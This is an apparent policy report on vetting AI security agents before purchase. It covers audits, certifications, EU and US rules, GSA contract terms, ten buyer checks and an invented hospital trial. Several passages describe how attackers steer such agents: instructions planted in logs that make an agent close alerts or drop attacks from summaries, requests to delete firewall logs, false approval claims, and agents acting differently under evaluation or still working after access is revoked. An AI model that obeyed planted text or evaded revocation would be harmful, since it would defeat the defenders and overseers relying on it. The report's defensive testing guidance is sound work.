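None of the fast tracks has a standard test of what an AI agent does when someone tries to mislead it. FedRAMP's indicators cover the service around the model, including logins, patches, configuration and incident response. The GSA's announcement of the AI lane mentions no test of a model's behaviour. The Software Fast Track assesses how a vendor develops its software, and Gatekeeper scans code. A triage agent could satisfy all 61 of FedRAMP's moderate indicators and still close an alert because an attacker had put an instruction to do so in a server log.

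Instruction 8430.01 comes closest to requiring a test of whether an intruder can steer an AI agent. For every AI-enabled capability, the military organisation that deploys it must assess the risks of that particular use, define measurable benchmarks, verify them before deployment and keep monitoring them afterwards. But the organisation chooses the benchmarks, and if it picks the share of alerts classified correctly, it will learn whether the agent works but not whether an intruder can steer it. Independent government tests could fill that gap if the testers include planted instructions among their attacks, which the instruction neither requires nor prevents.

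Finding people to run such tests may be harder than requiring them. Carroll reports that assessors have asked for paperwork about physical hardware when the system was in the cloud, and expects AI to widen the gap between what assessors know and what they have to judge. Carroll proposes publishing a short list of critical controls and, once a system meets them, replacing the rest of the checklist with AI red teams, which are agents that continually attack the system while it is in use. Programmes would have to budget for these agents, which can be wrong and which staff may trust too readily. Their collected findings would also be valuable to a real intruder. But the agents would test the running system, and could test it again on the day the vendor changed the model.

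## Certificates, vendor statements, product law and contract terms

A hospital, bank or city usually has no authorizing official and no team to test a product by attacking it before purchase. It relies on legal and contractual rights and on documents from others, such as the vendor's executives or auditors the vendor pays. Most of these documents and rights predate AI security agents, and they cover little of an agent's behaviour, as the table shows.

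| Instrument | Who examines what | Period covered | Time to obtain | What it says about an agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm tests the vendor's internal controls | One day (Type 1) or usually 3 to 12 months (Type 2) | Weeks to more than a year | Nothing, unless the vendor lists a control for it |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | A certification body audits how the vendor manages security | Three years, with yearly visits | Usually several months | Nothing directly |
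| US secure-software attestation | The vendor describes how it develops software | From signature until it stops being true | Days, if the practices exist | Nothing |
| Common Criteria certificate | A licensed laboratory tests one version of a product | That version | Many months | Only the functions the vendor submitted |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The maker or an outside body checks the product against legal requirements | The years in which the maker supports the product | Full rules start in December 2027 | General security duties, no test of hostile text |
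| GSA's AI contract clause | The government may test the model | The contract | Starts with the contract | The vendor must report changes that weaken safeguards |

### What auditors look at

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants devised SOC 2 reports for companies that handle other people's data. The vendor describes its own system and lists its controls, such as cancelling a departing employee's accounts within a day. An auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls suit their purpose and, in a Type 2 report, whether they worked throughout the period audited. Security is the only compulsory subject, though vendors can add others, such as confidentiality. Vendors can also leave their suppliers out of the audit. For an AI security agent, the excluded supplier may be the company whose model assesses the alerts.

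Auditors usually check a sample. Suppose a vendor had 100 credentials to cancel during the year and missed one, as LiteLLM did with the key behind its October compromise. An auditor who checks 25 at random has a 25% chance of finding it. If the vendor missed ten, the chance of finding at least one is about 95%. A SOC 2 report is therefore decent evidence that a vendor isn't habitually careless, but weak evidence that it hasn't made the single mistake an attacker needs.

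It also provides little information about any particular release. An auditor can confirm that two people approve every release, but the LiteLLM attacker used tokens stolen from two engineers to start and approve one, and the log would have appeared to show that the rule was followed.

An ISO/IEC 27001 audit checks whether the vendor has a working system for finding and treating its security risks. The auditor first reads the documents, then checks whether staff follow them. The current edition lists 93 reference controls, and the vendor must explain which ones it uses in a "statement of applicability". Buyers often see only the certificate, so they should ask for the statement too. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42001, applies the same approach to managing AI. An auditor for that standard can establish that a company assesses the risks of its AI agent, but does not test the agent by attacking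 it.

Many buyers don't read even the evidence they could get. Sulat's *The $300 million compliance factory that certified nothing* argues that a buyer who sees a SOC 2 badge probably never asks for the full report of about 80 pages, and would struggle to judge it anyway. The piece is commentary without survey data, but its argument fits what buyers told Debate Security. It doesn't mention the easier option of reading only the auditor's opinion and the list of exceptions (tests the vendor failed).

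### The allegations against Delve

Those exceptions are informative only if the auditor did the tests. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of producing fake evidence, writing auditors' conclusions for them and skipping major requirements while telling clients that they complied in full (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). According to the post, the auditors were Indian "certification mills" that Delve presented as American firms.

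Delve disputes the allegations. According to Inc., it attributes the similarity between its clients' reports to standard industry templates. Infinity Compliance reports that Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated". Templates could well explain why two reports describe a firewall in the same words. The more serious allegation is that conclusions were written before the auditor had seen any evidence, which templates would not explain.

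DeepDelver later offered a video and Slack messages to support the allegations, according to Briefly's *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about 'fake compliance'*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve also left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. Captain Compliance sells compliance services, and Delve's departure does not prove the allegations. Some of the coverage was unreliable. Inc. listed the AI company Lovable among the clients leaving Delve, but Infinity Compliance reports that Lovable said it was not a customer. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, had not verified the allegations but thought them specific enough to take seriously, and a buyer has no good reason to conclude more than that.

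LiteLLM had obtained its security certifications through Delve, according to Briefly, and attackers published malicious versions of its software within days of DeepDelver's post. The audit was not necessarily to blame, because an honest auditor could have passed LiteLLM a month before the breach. A thorough one might have objected to how LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner, but it is unclear whether Delve's auditors looked at this.

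Delve promised certification in days instead of months. A Type 1 report, which describes a single day, can be ready that quickly, but a Type 2 report on three months of operation can't unless the vendor was already collecting the evidence. A buyer who demands a certificate within days therefore encourages the kind of report that DeepDelver described. The buyer can at least check the auditor quickly, because American states publish lists of licensed accounting firms and accreditation bodies can confirm who may issue ISO certificates.

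### The federal attestation form

An attestation is a vendor's own statement, made without an auditor. After the SolarWinds attack, the US government tried to make these statements more useful by standardizing them. An executive order in May 2021 directed NIST to write guidance on secure development. In 2022 and 2023, the White House budget office, OMB, told agencies to collect attestations that vendors followed the guidance, and told CISA to write a common form and keep a central repository, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). The form came out in March 2024. If a vendor could not sign it, an agency needed an extension from OMB to keep using the product, according to Inside Government Contracts (2026).

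On the form, the vendor states whether it follows a few practices, including separating and protecting its software build environments, tracking the origin of its code and checking for flaws. The chief executive or a delegate signs it, and a knowingly false answer can be a federal crime.

The Trump administration first dropped a plan to write the form into procurement rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). On 23 January 2026, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) ended the requirement by rescinding both earlier memoranda. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and write their own assurance policies. They may keep using the form, and they may put a right to a software bill of materials into contracts. For cloud platforms, OMB says the bill of materials should describe the running environment,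 which is the right request to make of a vendor that hosts its agent.

OMB argued that the mandate imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes", kept agencies from tailoring their requirements, and did not address insecure hardware. "Unproven" is fair, because the form existed for less than two years before OMB made it optional, too short a time to learn whether vendors that signed had fewer breaches. The objection about tailoring is also reasonable, since the maker of a calendar had to answer the same questions as the maker of a program that runs in the Windows kernel.

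The complaint that the attestation is burdensome is weaker. Lipner, who directs SAFECode, an industry association for software security, wrote that it was not especially burdensome because any company with a mature security programme already produces the evidence. His view carries some weight because an association of software companies would normally be the first to complain about paperwork. SAFECode objected instead that the form covered only part of NIST's guidance.

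The usual objection to self-attestation is that a careless or dishonest vendor will sign, and SolarWinds' public security statement gave its customers no warning. Sonatype's *OMB Rolled Back the Rules. Security Did Not Get Easier* calls for continuous evidence from the systems that build the software instead of a form filed afterwards. Sonatype benefits from this argument because it sells tools for securing software components, but FedRAMP's 20x programme rests on the same idea.

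On the other side, Mackey, who works for the security company Black Duck, argues that a supplier's statement keeps the supplier accountable for what it delivers. The best argument for the form may be that its questions were specific. Anyone at LiteLLM who read the item on separate build environments before March would have had to fix the shared pipeline, refuse to sign, or sign something false. A web page saying that the vendor takes security seriously doesn't force that choice.

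A hospital can still send the form to a vendor, but it may get fewer signatures than before because federal agencies no longer all require it. The hospital also has no equivalent of OMB to decide what happens when a vendor refuses to sign.

### Common Criteria and the daily update

Common Criteria, ISO/IEC 15408, is an international standard for evaluating the security of products. The vendor writes a document stating the product's security functions and the version and settings it is submitting. A licensed laboratory tests those claims, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Around 30 countries recognise one another's certificates, at least for the lighter evaluations. The best-known scale runs from level 1 to level 7 and measures how deeply the laboratory examined the product. A level 4 product is not necessarily safer than a level 2 product,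 because its vendor may have made narrower claims.

The certificate covers the version submitted for testing. This works for smartcards, which hardly change, but has always worked badly for general software. Microsoft released Windows 2000 in February 2000, but it was not certified until October 2002, a year after Windows XP went on sale. An AI security tool that changes daily would be about 180 versions past the tested one by the end of a six-month evaluation.

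Under the scheme, a vendor can submit an analysis of what it changed, and the authority can extend the certificate if the changes are minor. Major changes need a new evaluation. The EU's version of the scheme also lets a laboratory assess the vendor's patching procedure, which later patches can then follow. These arrangements work for code fixes whose effects an engineer can describe, but if a vendor replaces the model inside a triage agent, nobody can list in advance which alerts it will judge differently.

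A buyer who insists on the certified version of a product gets stability but misses later fixes, while a buyer who takes every update ends up running a version the certificate doesn't cover. CrowdStrike's customers were in a similar position in 2024, when they ran a certified driver with an uncertified content file.

An evaluation could still be useful for the kind of outside monitor that Amer and colleagues describe, which blocks named actions. Such a monitor is small and rarely needs to change, so a laboratory could test it once and the result would stay valid even if the model behind it changed every week.

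### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

From 11 December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will make product security a condition of sale for hardware and software with a digital connection. The date for cybersecurity assessments of new products has not changed, according to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026). The Act sorts products into classes, and many security products fall into the stricter ones.

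| Class | Examples | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Most software | The maker assesses its own product |
| Important, Class I | Antivirus software, password managers, systems that collect and analyse security logs | Self-assessment if the maker applies the EU's harmonised standards, otherwise an outside body |
| Important, Class II | Firewalls, intrusion detection and prevention systems | An outside body or an EU certification scheme |
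| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | EU certification where the Commission requires it, otherwise as for Class II |

Matheson, a law firm, explains that a product's class determines whether its maker may assess the product itself. According to Kaamel, a firewall maker, for example, needs an outside assessment or a suitable European certification before it can put the CE mark on its product.

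Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a product's class depends on its core function. An agent that reads security logs probably belongs in Class I, and one that blocks traffic by itself comes close to intrusion prevention, which is in Class II, so the stricter class roughly matches the greater privilege. But a code scanner such as Trivy is on neither list of important products, and its maker would probably assess the product's compliance itself, even though the scanner often runs in the same environment as the passwords for publishing software. The Act also covers remote processing that a product needs to work, but mostly leaves out services that run entirely on the vendor's servers. It probably covers an agent that installs software on a hospital's laptops, but may not cover one that only reads a copy of the logs in the vendor's cloud.

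Outside assessment could become a bottleneck like the one at FedRAMP. According to TechTarget, the legal process for designating the assessment bodies began only on 11 June 2026. That leaves 18 months to appoint them and assess every Class II product.

One part of the Act, the duty to report, already applies. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that since 11 September 2026 makers have had to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. The first warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. For an exploited flaw, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act*. SAFECode notes that the duty covers products that were already on the market. Makers report to the authorities and must also inform affected users, which helps a hospital directly. A warning after 24 hours would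 be too late for a malicious release like the one LiteLLM removed within three hours. It could help in a case like Checkmarx's, where the attackers came back after 30 days with a credential that still worked.

The Act's rules on updates may matter more to buyers than its assessments. Users must be able to postpone automatic security updates or opt out of them. CrowdStrike's customers had no such choice in 2024. Makers must also ship security updates separately from new features where that is technically feasible, and draw up a software bill of materials.

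A change that affects a product's compliance or intended purpose counts as a "substantial modification" and needs a fresh assessment, while an ordinary security fix normally does not. Replacing the model inside an agent may or may not count as a substantial modification, and the vendor will be the first to decide. The Act sets no tolerable rate of successful prompt injection. It requires makers to limit what attackers can reach and to ship without known exploitable flaws, but an assessor could overlook that as a reason to test an agent with hostile text.

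### GSA's terms for buying AI

In October 2026 the GSA issued a contract clause that covers some of what certificates leave out. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that contracting officers could use the clause at once and that it took effect on 19 October, ahead of formal rulemaking. It applies to chatbots, agentic systems and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Where it applies, it overrides the vendor's own terms of service, including click-through terms. That matters because standard terms often let a vendor change its service at any time.

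The vendor must tell the government within seven calendar days of any material change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases bias, or makes its output worse or less truthful. Of the terms in these instruments, this one comes closest to covering an agent's resistance to attack. However, the notice can come after the change, so an agent may run for a week with weaker defences. The vendor also has to know that the change did harm, and a vendor that never tests its agent against planted instructions will have nothing to report. NSPM-11 is stricter on paper because it requires prior approval.

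The government may run automated assessments of the model for safety, truthfulness, bias and "other factors determined by the Government", and may suspend its use at any time. An agency could use that right to try prompt injection every month. Most of the public argument was about a different test, for "unsolicited ideological content". Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, who does not know exactly what the phrase means. Will also quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who called the final terms a significant improvement on the drafts.

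The clause protects "government usage context", meaning records that exist because the government used the AI and that reveal how it works. This protection is valuable for a security agent because an intruder could learn a great deal from a list of the alerts it investigated and ignored, even if the list contained no secret documents. Firms that provide hosting, support or maintenance may see government data only as far as the contract requires. Subcontractors that handle the data also take on duties under the clause, which should therefore cover the company that supplies the model to an agent's vendor.

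The vendor has 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause. According to Venable (2026), the June draft applied that deadline to any known breach of the terms and to the discovery of incidents. The draft also required vendors to disclose every model they used. Parker Poe (2026) found that it required 30 days' written notice before a vendor changed model providers, and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that it banned training on government data. Will's account of the final clause mentions the seven-day notice but not the 30-day one, so anyone borrowing the wording should work from the October text and add the earlier notice if it is missing. For an agent, 30 days' warning of a new model is more useful than a report a week after the switch, because the buyer can repeat its tests before the change.

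If the government ends a contract for cause, the clause caps the decommissioning costs the vendor owes at 25% of the affected order. On a $240,000 order that is $60,000, which is enough to remove an agent but far less than the $20m of damage in the hospital example. Other terms would have to cover that damage.

Cities and states can buy technology through some GSA schedules, but they should not assume that a clause about federal data protects theirs. They can copy the terms into their own contracts, and so can hospitals and banks. Large vendors may refuse to give small buyers the 30-day notice or to let the contract override their standard terms. The right to suspend use is easier to secure because the buyer's staff can revoke the agent's credentials at any time, so the contract only has to settle whether the buyer keeps paying.

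## Minimum checks for an AI security agent, and how to do them in days

A contract can give a buyer the right to test an AI security agent and switch it off, but the buyer still has to choose the tests. The closest thing to official advice on which tests to choose is the joint guidance on all kinds of AI agents that CISA (2026) and five partner agencies issued on 1 May 2026. The agencies belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

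The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), sorts the risks into five groups and gives an invented scenario for each.

- Privilege: an intruder takes over a minor tool attached to a purchasing agent, inherits the agent's excessive access and approves payments. The audit logs look normal because the agent made the payments under its own name.
- Design and configuration: a support agent checks its permissions once, at start-up. An intruder who has taken over one of its components can keep using those old permissions.
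- Behaviour: somebody outside the IT team asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". It does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs.
- Structure: closely connected agents pass on each other's errors until one of them picks a malicious tool.
- Accountability: several agents contribute to a wrong decision, and scattered logs make it hard to tell which one caused it.

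The log-deletion scenario is the most worrying for a buyer of security tools, because an intruder would want the firewall logs deleted and in this scenario only has to ask politely.

The agencies advise that, until standards mature, organisations should assume agents may misbehave and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. The cases support this advice, since most of the failures came in updates after the buyer had finished checking.

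The agencies also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Cutting a server off the network is neither, so a literal reading would rule out most of the agents that buyers are being urged to adopt. In July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more positive. It called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders and recommended starting with lower-risk uses, then adding autonomy only as assurance matures. The two documents are consistent if the low-risk rule describes where a buyer should start.

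Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) counts over 100 recommendations in the agencies' 30 pages of guidance. The recommendations have no legal force, though the law firm thinks they may influence what regulators expect. The agencies do not rank them or estimate how long each one takes, so a buyer with a week has to choose among them.

### Ten checks

The list below includes only recommendations that a real failure or an experiment supports and that a buyer can check within a working day. This excludes some sensible ideas, such as reputation scores for agents. The hours are rough estimates for one experienced engineer.

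| Check | Case or experiment behind it | Proof | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known suppliers and model provider | The Trivy theft spread to LiteLLM | A list of every company whose code, model or staff can reach the buyer's data | 4 |
| Signed releases with build provenance | Attackers used stolen credentials to publish LiteLLM's March versions | The buyer verifies the release it will install | 2 |
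| Own identity and short-lived credentials | LiteLLM's leaked key worked for 136 days | An account that the buyer creates, with an expiry time | 2 |
| Least privilege | Customers gave SolarWinds' Orion administrator passwords | The system refuses when the buyer tries forbidden actions with the agent's credentials | 6 |
| Human approval of irreversible acts | AI code reviewers believed false claims of approval | A test deletion waits for a person | 3 |
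| Hostile-input test | Planted text spoiled 96% of a model's log summaries | Results on the buyer's own test alerts | 6 |
| Logs the buyer holds | The Justice Department spotted Orion's odd traffic for itself | The agent's credentials cannot change or delete the logs | 2 |
| Staged updates with rollback | CrowdStrike sent one faulty file to everyone | The buyer delays one update and reverses another | 3 |
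| Prompt incident notice | Trivy's first warning came 18 days before the malicious release | A contract term, a named contact and an account of the last incident | 2 |
| Off switch the buyer has tested | A Checkmarx login still worked 30 days after the company replaced its credentials | The buyer cuts off access and times the agent's last action | 2 |

The checks total 32 hours. An agent that fails a check may still be usable with fewer permissions. For example, one that cannot reverse an update can be limited to reading and recommending while the vendor fixes the problem. But a buyer should refuse an agent that it cannot switch off, or one whose vendor will not name the model provider.

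The supplier list has to include add-on tools, often called skills, because many agents can load them. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that a security firm found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on the marketplace of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. The marketplace required no formal review or signing before publication. A later scan of 98,380 skills on several platforms confirmed only 157 as malicious, so the risk depends heavily on their source. The Five Eyes agencies recommend a list of approved tools and versions, and the buyer should check that the agent cannot add to it.

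Build provenance is the weakest of the ten checks, as October's malicious LiteLLM release showed. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the buyer can instead ask the vendor to pin the model version and give notice before changing it.

Least privilege takes longer to check than most buyers expect. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides it into several levels, including which tools the agent can see, what it may use them on, how much data they return, and how much authority it can pass to another agent. For example, a rule that lets an agent isolate computers might also specify which ones. The paper also recommends counting false refusals and delays as well as blocked attacks. These matter in security work because they can keep an agent from isolating an infected laptop in time.

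*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes two kinds of power that testing one permission at a time can also miss. An agent with no access to patient records may be able to approve someone else's request for them, and may influence other agents that do have access. So the engineer should also check what the agent can approve and which systems act on its output.

Buyers and vendors can each assume the other has set these limits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides the work so that developers limit permissions to the current task, organisations deploying agents decide which actions need fresh authorization, and cloud platforms provide isolated environments. A buyer deploying an agent can check its own authorization rules without waiting for the developer or cloud platform.

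The approval check can fail if an analyst approves a deletion based on the agent's summary, because an attacker may have influenced that text. The approval screen should therefore show the original log lines, and a system outside the agent should decide which actions need approval. The Five Eyes agencies likewise want people to decide in advance which actions need approval, and want any request to delete logs held until a person has reviewed it.

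For the hostile-input test, the engineer mixes about 100 planted instructions into ordinary alerts. The instructions should look like real traffic, because the agencies warn that agents may behave differently when evaluated. The engineer should also ask which alerts the agent can never close. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the network of a very large technology company and found that a language model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw but also discarded 31–44% of the attacks. Canale then added fixed rules that sent the most suspicious alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only when it was highly confident. With those rules, the model discarded none of the 25 attacks it decided on in three simulated networks, but it discarded four attacks in three new networks.

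Those results probably overstate real-world performance. The simulation included every log needed, and on one set of real login records Canale's systems found the intruders only once within a workable number of false alarms. But a rule that certain alerts always reach a person is easy to verify, and planted text cannot override it.

The incident clause should cover stolen credentials as well as leaked customer data. Trivy's warning on 1 March was about a stolen access token, and under a narrower clause a vendor could have decided it didn't have to give notice. Buyers should also keep the agent's logs for at least a year, since the SolarWinds back door ran for eight and a half months. CISA advises storing logs on a separate platform protected from tampering.

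### Adjusting the list to the agent's privileges

An agent that only reads needs no approval step, and testing its permissions might take three hours instead of six. Together, these changes save about six of the 32 hours. The saving is small because the supplier and update checks matter just as much for a low-privilege agent, as the Trivy case showed. Higher privilege levels add requirements.

| Level of privilege | Added requirement | What to watch for |
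|---|---|---|
| Read and report | No passwords stored beside the agent, and no way to send data anywhere except its own service | Summaries that leave out an attack |
| Recommend | Staff judge a sample of alerts before seeing the agent's verdict | Real attacks it wanted to close |
| Act reversibly | A tested undo for each command, a cap on actions per hour, and a list of machines it may not touch | Wrongful isolations and the time taken to undo them |
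| Act irreversibly | A person approves each act in a separate system | Every act |

Researchers have described similar arrangements. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a response agent that may take reversible steps only after a second agent has verified the evidence, and that always leaves irreversible steps to a person. Verification took a median of 0.07 seconds in a process that lasted about six seconds. *AgentSOC* (2026) ranks possible responses by their effect on the business and sends high-risk ones to a person, so that analysts can build trust before fuller automation.

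Other schemes grade agents by autonomy instead of privilege. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) has four stages, from agents that assist a human decision-maker to agents that work largely alone within policy limits, and ties progress to demonstrated reliability. Buyers should assess autonomy and privilege separately. An agent that only makes recommendations has little autonomy, but if it holds an administrator's password, anyone who hijacks it gets all the access that password gives.

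### Whether the agent works

Most of the ten checks test whether an agent could do harm. In an open letter on 27 August 2026, a group of technology companies offered some measures of whether security products are useful. The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, argued that there was "a limited window" to strengthen defences before AI-enabled attacks became much more widespread. More than 100 companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Crellin, 2026, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*).

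The letter asks every organisation to demand more security from what it buys. It also asks security companies to measure their progress by coverage (how many organisations they protect), by how fast they contain attacks, and by whether fixes work. Rob Smith (2026), in *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire*, observes that it contains no deadlines or targets, and that several signatories sell the kind of defence it recommends. He suggests holding them to it with five questions:

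- What share of your customers actually run these AI defences, and what do they cost on top of the current contract?
- What were your median and 95th-percentile times to contain an attack, this year and last?
- How often do you retest fixes, and how many failed the first retest?
- What does the promised hands-on help cost a 200-bed rural hospital, and how many such hospitals have enrolled?
- How much of your own code did a model write, and who reviews it?

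These are good questions, and a vendor that tracks the figures could answer them within two days. But the answers come from the vendor's own records, and containment speed in particular can mislead. In one of Canale's simulations, people who reviewed every alert contained 32 of 73 attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes. Automatic containment was faster, with a median of 8.9 minutes, but it contained only 17 attacks, and about two of its 16 actions a day were wrongful.

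A vendor could truthfully advertise the faster system as three times quicker, even though it stopped about half as many attacks, because the median time covers only contained attacks. Buyers should therefore ask for the share of attacks contained and the number of wrongful actions along with the median time.

The letter gives coverage as the number of organisations protected, but a hospital needs to know what share of its own machines and alerts the agent can monitor. To check a fix, the buyer can rerun the original attack and variations on it after the agent reports a repair.

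### From the first call to day 90

The checks fit into five working days, followed by a trial on the real network.

1. Days 1 and 2 are for documents. The engineer collects the supplier list, verifies the release, settles the incident clause and asks Smith's questions. If the vendor has an audit report, the auditor's opinion and the list of exceptions are worth an hour. The engineer also builds a test network with copies of old alerts.
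2. Days 3 to 5 are for tests in isolation. The agent runs on the test network with dummy accounts while the engineer works through the other seven checks, which take 24 hours in total.
3. From day 6 the agent runs read-only on the real network, under provisional approval. A one-page record names the person responsible, the product and model versions, the machines covered, the expiry date, and the results that would justify more power.
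4. The buyer widens the agent's powers only when it has recorded those results, and only for the machines they cover.
5. On day 90 the agent's credentials expire. The buyer can issue new ones at whatever level the results support.

The buyer should write down the required results on day 5, before anyone becomes attached to the product. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the agent's isolations would be wrong, it needs 59 recommended isolations with no errors, or 93 with one. Staff should judge each case before they see the agent's recommendation, because it is easier to agree with a recommendation than to check it.

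A fixed date does not account for a product that changes on day 40. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent's authority should depend on whether the evidence behind it still applies. In practice, if the vendor replaces the model, the agent goes back to read-only access until it passes the hostile-input test again, which takes about six hours of work. An ordinary bug fix in the reporting screen would not trigger this. The Five Eyes agencies similarly recommend rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves strangely.

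A buyer under attack can put two engineers on the first week's work and start read-only use after about three days, though some of the work depends on how fast the vendor answers. Testing on the real network to save time would be unwise, because a mistake in the privilege test could disable a real administrator's account.

### The hospital's 90 days

This example is invented, like the hospital's figures in the earlier model. On day 1 the vendor names its model provider, its cloud host and a small firm that writes its connectors. It cannot offer a release to verify, because the agent runs on the vendor's own servers. It agrees to keep the model version fixed and to give 14 days' notice of a change. The hospital wanted 30 days, but 14 days is plenty of time for a six-hour test.

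On day 3 the engineer finds that the role the vendor's installer requests can disable administrators' accounts, and replaces it with a narrower one. On day 4, four of the 100 planted instructions cause the agent to leave an attack out of a summary, so the hospital requires that the most serious alerts go to a person whatever the agent concludes. On day 5 the engineer withdraws the agent's access, but the agent keeps working for 50 minutes using a stored permission. This is the flaw in the agencies' scenario about the support agent, and no document had mentioned it. The hospital cuts the life of each permission to five minutes and adds a firewall rule that blocks the agent completely.

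The five-day check costs about $8,000 in lost protection and $6,000 in engineering time (40 hours at $150 an hour). In the model, the check avoids $133,000 in harm.

Read-only use starts on day 6. The agent recommends isolating about two office laptops a day, and one recommendation is wrong because the laptop was running an ordinary backup. The hospital therefore needs 93 recommendations instead of 59, and reaches that number on day 52 instead of day 35. From then on, the agent may isolate up to five office laptops an hour by itself. On the wards, it has made 20 recommendations by day 90, three of them wrong, so a person still approves isolations there.

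On day 90 the hospital issues new credentials for a year with the same limits. The limits keep the agent away from ward machines, which reduces the protection it provides. By the earlier figures, full protection is worth $600,000 a year, and the expected harm from the agent after the full review is $200,000 a year. If the limits halve that harm, they save $100,000 a year, so they are worth keeping as long as they reduce the agent's protection by less than a sixth.

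### What buyers can share

Five of the checks cover the product itself, so buyers can share the results. They are the supplier list, build provenance, the hostile-input test, the handling of updates and the vendor's incident record, and together they take 17 of the 32 hours. Ten hospitals working separately would spend 170 hours on them. If the hospitals divided these checks, each could do its share in under two hours and use the time saved for harder tests. The other checks concern the buyer's own network, such as which accounts the agent can reach and whether somebody answers an approval request at 3 a.m.

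The Five Eyes agencies recommend sharing the results of agent evaluations, and the August letter asks security companies to share tested playbooks and verified fixes. It also calls for hospitals, water utilities and local governments to get authorised testing and hands-on support. If vendors pay for such tests, the buyers' group should still choose the tests, so that vendors do not control the evidence about their own products.

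A shared result needs to include the product version, model version, settings and date. Without them, buyers might mistake it for a general approval, as people did with the FDA's list of antibody tests in 2020. The group should keep the planted texts private and publish only how many succeeded, so that attackers cannot learn from them. Some software contracts forbid customers from publishing test results, so buyers need to strike out that term before signing.

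To discourage free-riding, a group might require each member to run one test before seeing the others' results. Hospitals that rely on one review share its mistakes, so each should still run its own privilege and off-switch tests.

### Objections

Provisional approval may become permanent, as the use of Microsoft's GCC High during its review did. Expiring credentials are a better safeguard than a written end date because nobody has to remember to enforce them. The hospital can also allow only one 30-day, read-only extension, signed by an executive who did not choose the product. Letting a read-only agent lapse would cost the hospital about $822 a day by the earlier figures, which is bearable while its older detection tools are still running.

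The objection is still partly right. By day 90 the analysts may depend on the agent, and an executive is likely to sign an extension during a wave of attacks. But the procedure at least records that someone extended the approval without the results, which an approval with no end date would not do.

People can approve a type of action in advance, which addresses another vendor objection, that human approval is too slow for attacks that finish in minutes. The objection is right about approvals given one at a time. CISA recommends naming staff who may carry out preapproved, tested containment actions during an incident, and a buyer can extend this to an agent, as the hospital did with its office laptops. Irreversible actions are rarely as urgent; for example, wiping a machine can wait until morning once it is isolated.

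Machines that must not go offline are harder. Isolating a medication server takes one reversible command, but a patient may miss a dose before anyone reverses it. About one in eight actions in Canale's simulation was wrongful, which would be far too high a rate for a ward. The people in that simulation responded in about half an hour, but a hospital without a night shift cannot match that. The buyer has to accept that a fast intruder may sometimes act before staff can respond, and focus on dividing up the network so that the intruder cannot reach these machines.

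Small vendors may struggle to comply with these checks, but they would struggle more with alternatives such as FedRAMP approval, which can cost a vendor millions of dollars. For most of the checks, a vendor only has to demonstrate its product. A five-person company can support a separate account, a narrow role and an off switch. It may find weekend incident response hardest, and a buyer could accept slower notice from a vendor whose agent has read-only access. Some good products will still lose out, and large vendors may refuse to answer a small hospital's questions. But careful new vendors can use the checks to prove their quality to buyers who would otherwise choose a famous name.

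Finally, if attackers take over an agent, customers will want the vendor to stop it within minutes. A strict reading of NSPM-11 would deny that power to companies selling to the military and intelligence agencies. Ordinary buyers can sign a contract that lets the vendor stop the agent or withdraw a release at once, with immediate notice, but requires the buyer's consent before the vendor changes the agent's behaviour or gives it more access.

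An intruder inside the vendor could abuse the vendor's right to stop the agent and shut it off for every customer just before an attack. The buyer therefore needs an alarm that sounds when the agent stops reporting, and older defences that work without the vendor. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, recommends verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. For a buyer, that means repeating the off-switch and privilege tests, which take about eight hours, before giving the agent new credentials. A military buyer bound by that reading of NSPM-11 could run the agent on its own machines and require the vendor to send a warning, so that its own staff decide whether to stop the agent.
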